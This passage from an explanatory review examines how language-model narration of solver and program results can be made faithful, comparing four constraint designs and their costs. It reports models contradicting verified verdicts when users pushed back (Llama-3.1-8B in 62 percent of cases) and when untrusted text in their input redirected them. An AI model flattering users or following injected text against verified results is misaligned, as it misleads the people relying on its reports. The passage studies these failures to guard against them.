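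In the revenue example, formalising means choosing to divide the change by the previous year's revenue, deciding means computing −8.0, and narrating means writing "fell 8.0 percent". Earlier work concentrated on the first two steps. A solver can supply a certificate, evidence that a separate program can check, but it covers only the verdict.

Huang and Deng worked with yes-or-no questions about whether a property holds. The model writes a logical formula that describes a counterexample, and the solver checks whether the formula can be true. If it can ("sat"), the property fails, and if it can't ("unsat"), the property holds. The narrating model therefore has to report "unsat" as "yes".

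Let v be the verdict, ρ(v) the answer that follows from it, and ê(a) the conclusion the model states in its text. The narration is faithful if ê(a) = ρ(v). To catch every wrong conclusion without rejecting a right one, a check has to compare ê(a) with ρ(v). Checking only that the model repeats the verdict correctly would miss "Growth was −8.0 percent, so revenue rose", which states the output correctly and then contradicts it.

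To check the model's conclusion against the correct one, ρ(v), software must be able to compute ρ(v) from the verdict v. If it can do that, it can also print ρ(v) in place of the model's conclusion. Conversely, if it can print the correct conclusion, it can compare the model's conclusion with it. Perfect detection and perfect replacement are therefore possible in exactly the same cases, those where the conclusion is computable from the verdict. In those cases, replacement removes every narration error. In all others, software has no correct conclusion to compare with the model's, so nothing it does to the text can guarantee that the conclusion is correct.

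The argument is nearly true by definition, but it shows where a guarantee is possible. One is possible for "Did revenue fall?", because the sign of −8.0 settles it, but not for "Is the firm in trouble?" The proof doesn't rule out other ways to make errors rarer on the second kind of question. The guarantee holds only if the formula captures what the user asked, and it covers the conclusion but not the explanation around it, so software could print "Revenue fell 8.0 percent" above a paragraph where the model describes a year of growth.

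How much this matters in practice depends on how often models misreport results. Huang and Deng gave verdicts on short formulas to five small open models but did not test any frontier models. With neutral prompts, only Llama-3.1-8B misreported any, in 4 of 240 cases. When a user insisted that the opposite was true and asked for a second look, Llama contradicted the verified verdict 62 percent of the time, while gpt-oss-20B never did. Untrusted text in a model's input could also often lead it to state the opposite of a correct verdict, and a warning in the prompt reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

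The rate with neutral prompts is far lower than the rate at which the mathematics models audited by Xu and colleagues contradicted their programs. This is probably in part because most of the models in this test just reported what they received. DeepSeek-R1, which tried to work out the formulas itself, often ran out of time when it had to answer before any narration.

Each of the faulty revenue sentences fares differently under the four designs:

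| Error | Output alone | Numbers by reference | Numbers checked | Conclusion computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rose" for "fell" | Blocked | Survives | Survives unless the check covers direction | Blocked in the conclusion |
| Growth in costs reported as revenue growth | Survives if the program returns it | Survives, but the reference reveals it | Survives unless the check covers what the number measures | Survives only if the rule uses the wrong variable |
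| "$8.0 million" for 8.0 percent | No unit appears, so the reader may supply the wrong one | Survives unless software also fills in the unit | Survives unless the check covers units | Blocked in the conclusion |
| Made-up 9.4 percent | Blocked unless typed into the program | Blocked unless the model may type digits | Marked or blocked | Blocked in the conclusion |
| Program divides by 230 | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

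### Training explanations to match a checker

A developer could train the model to write explanations that fit the verified result, rather than limit what it can write. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried a form of this with several kinds of checker, including one for facts about computer programs. For each program, the model wrote an explanation in English and a set of short claims in a fixed format. One claim gave the time complexity, or how the running time grows with the size of the input.

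During training, a small classifier predicted the checker's label from the model's internal activity while the model processed the explanation. Training adjusted the model to make that prediction easier. In the main test on code, the classifier's predictions matched the checker's labels 98.6 percent of the time.

The English explanations did not improve. For selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item and moves it into place, the model's formatted claims were right. They gave the time complexity as O(n²), meaning that doubling the length of the list roughly quadruples the time. But the English explanation, though fluent, described a different program, which adds up the numbers in a list in one pass and has a time complexity of O(n).

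In a controlled rerun with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the classifier reached 100 percent accuracy, but the explanations stated the right time complexity in about 18 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three options. A version of GPT-2 pretrained on English did no better than one trained from scratch.

The training data partly explain this failure. Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately paired programs with explanations of other programs, so the model learned to write unrelated text. They argue that the extra training couldn't correct this because it adjusted the model's internal activity and put no direct pressure on the words it produced. Making that part of the training up to 10,000 times stronger didn't change the text. They recommend next trying training that rewards the text itself, which this experiment didn't test.

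It does show that a model can have the right information, and even state it correctly in a fixed format, yet contradict it in its explanation. In the selection sort example, software that displayed only the formatted claim would have given the reader the right answer.

### What the designs cost

All four designs work best when the answer is a value that a program can return. If the user asks why revenue fell, a program can show that most of the fall came from one region, but it can't determine whether a competitor or a strike was responsible. If the user asks whether the fall was serious, a designer can make the answer computable by defining any fall of more than 5 percent as serious. But that threshold is itself a judgement, hard-coded like the values in the previous section.

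Systems that enforce a guarantee therefore have to withhold some answers. *FinVeriQA* refuses requests for financial advice, such as "Should I sell my shares?", before any model runs. *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026) describes a system that prepares business reports in advance and reruns a database query for every number. It hides any part of a report that fails this check and shows no report if every part fails. Ifargan and colleagues' system abandons the whole paper if the model writes a placeholder for a missing number. Withholding an answer is reasonable in these cases, but a user who gets nothing may turn to an ordinary chat assistant that answers without any check.

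Stiff writing is less of a problem than it used to be. Older systems filled in hand-written templates, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note can strictly prevent made-up content, but take a lot of work, suit only one subject and "may sound robotic". When a model wrote the text around the references, its biographies matched a set of reference texts about as closely as its ordinary writing did, and its basketball summaries matched slightly less closely. Weaker models did worse with references. On 32 questions about company finances, requiring references reduced the number of acceptable answers from 30 to 21 for GPT-3.5 and from 30 to 28 for GPT-4.

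Tighter control can also reduce token use and time. In Fan and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek, reports with fixed claims used about 40 percent fewer input tokens than freely written ones and took 77 seconds instead of 112. The researchers didn't ask readers which reports they preferred, so the tests don't show whether the reports read well.

The most serious problem with these designs is that they all faithfully report the results of wrong programs. If the revenue program divides by 230, the reader gets −8.7 percent from the first design, "Revenue fell 8.7 percent" from the second and fourth, and the same sentence with a mark beside it from the third. The system in *From Question-First to Analyst-First* would reproduce the number from its own query and publish it, because its check guards "arithmetic faithfulness, not definitional correctness".

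A mark may also make readers less careful. Solatorio warns that users could take a mark on a number as a guarantee of the whole answer, and *FinVerify* (2026) similarly warns of "false assurance", since software that accepts a financial claim hasn't audited it. In the study of basketball summaries, visible sources made people more confident but not more accurate, which is a little evidence for this concern.

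A wrong definition is easier to catch if the check doesn't rely on the model's program. *VeriFin* (2026) recomputes a financial claim from the figures in a company's official filings. Its formulas come from a registry based on the teaching materials of the CFA Institute, which certifies investment professionals. *VeriFin* would compute −8.0 and report that this conflicts with the stated −8.7. This works for standard measures such as revenue growth. If a firm has invented its own measure, the registry may have no formula for it, and someone would have to supply a definition and check that it matches what the firm means.
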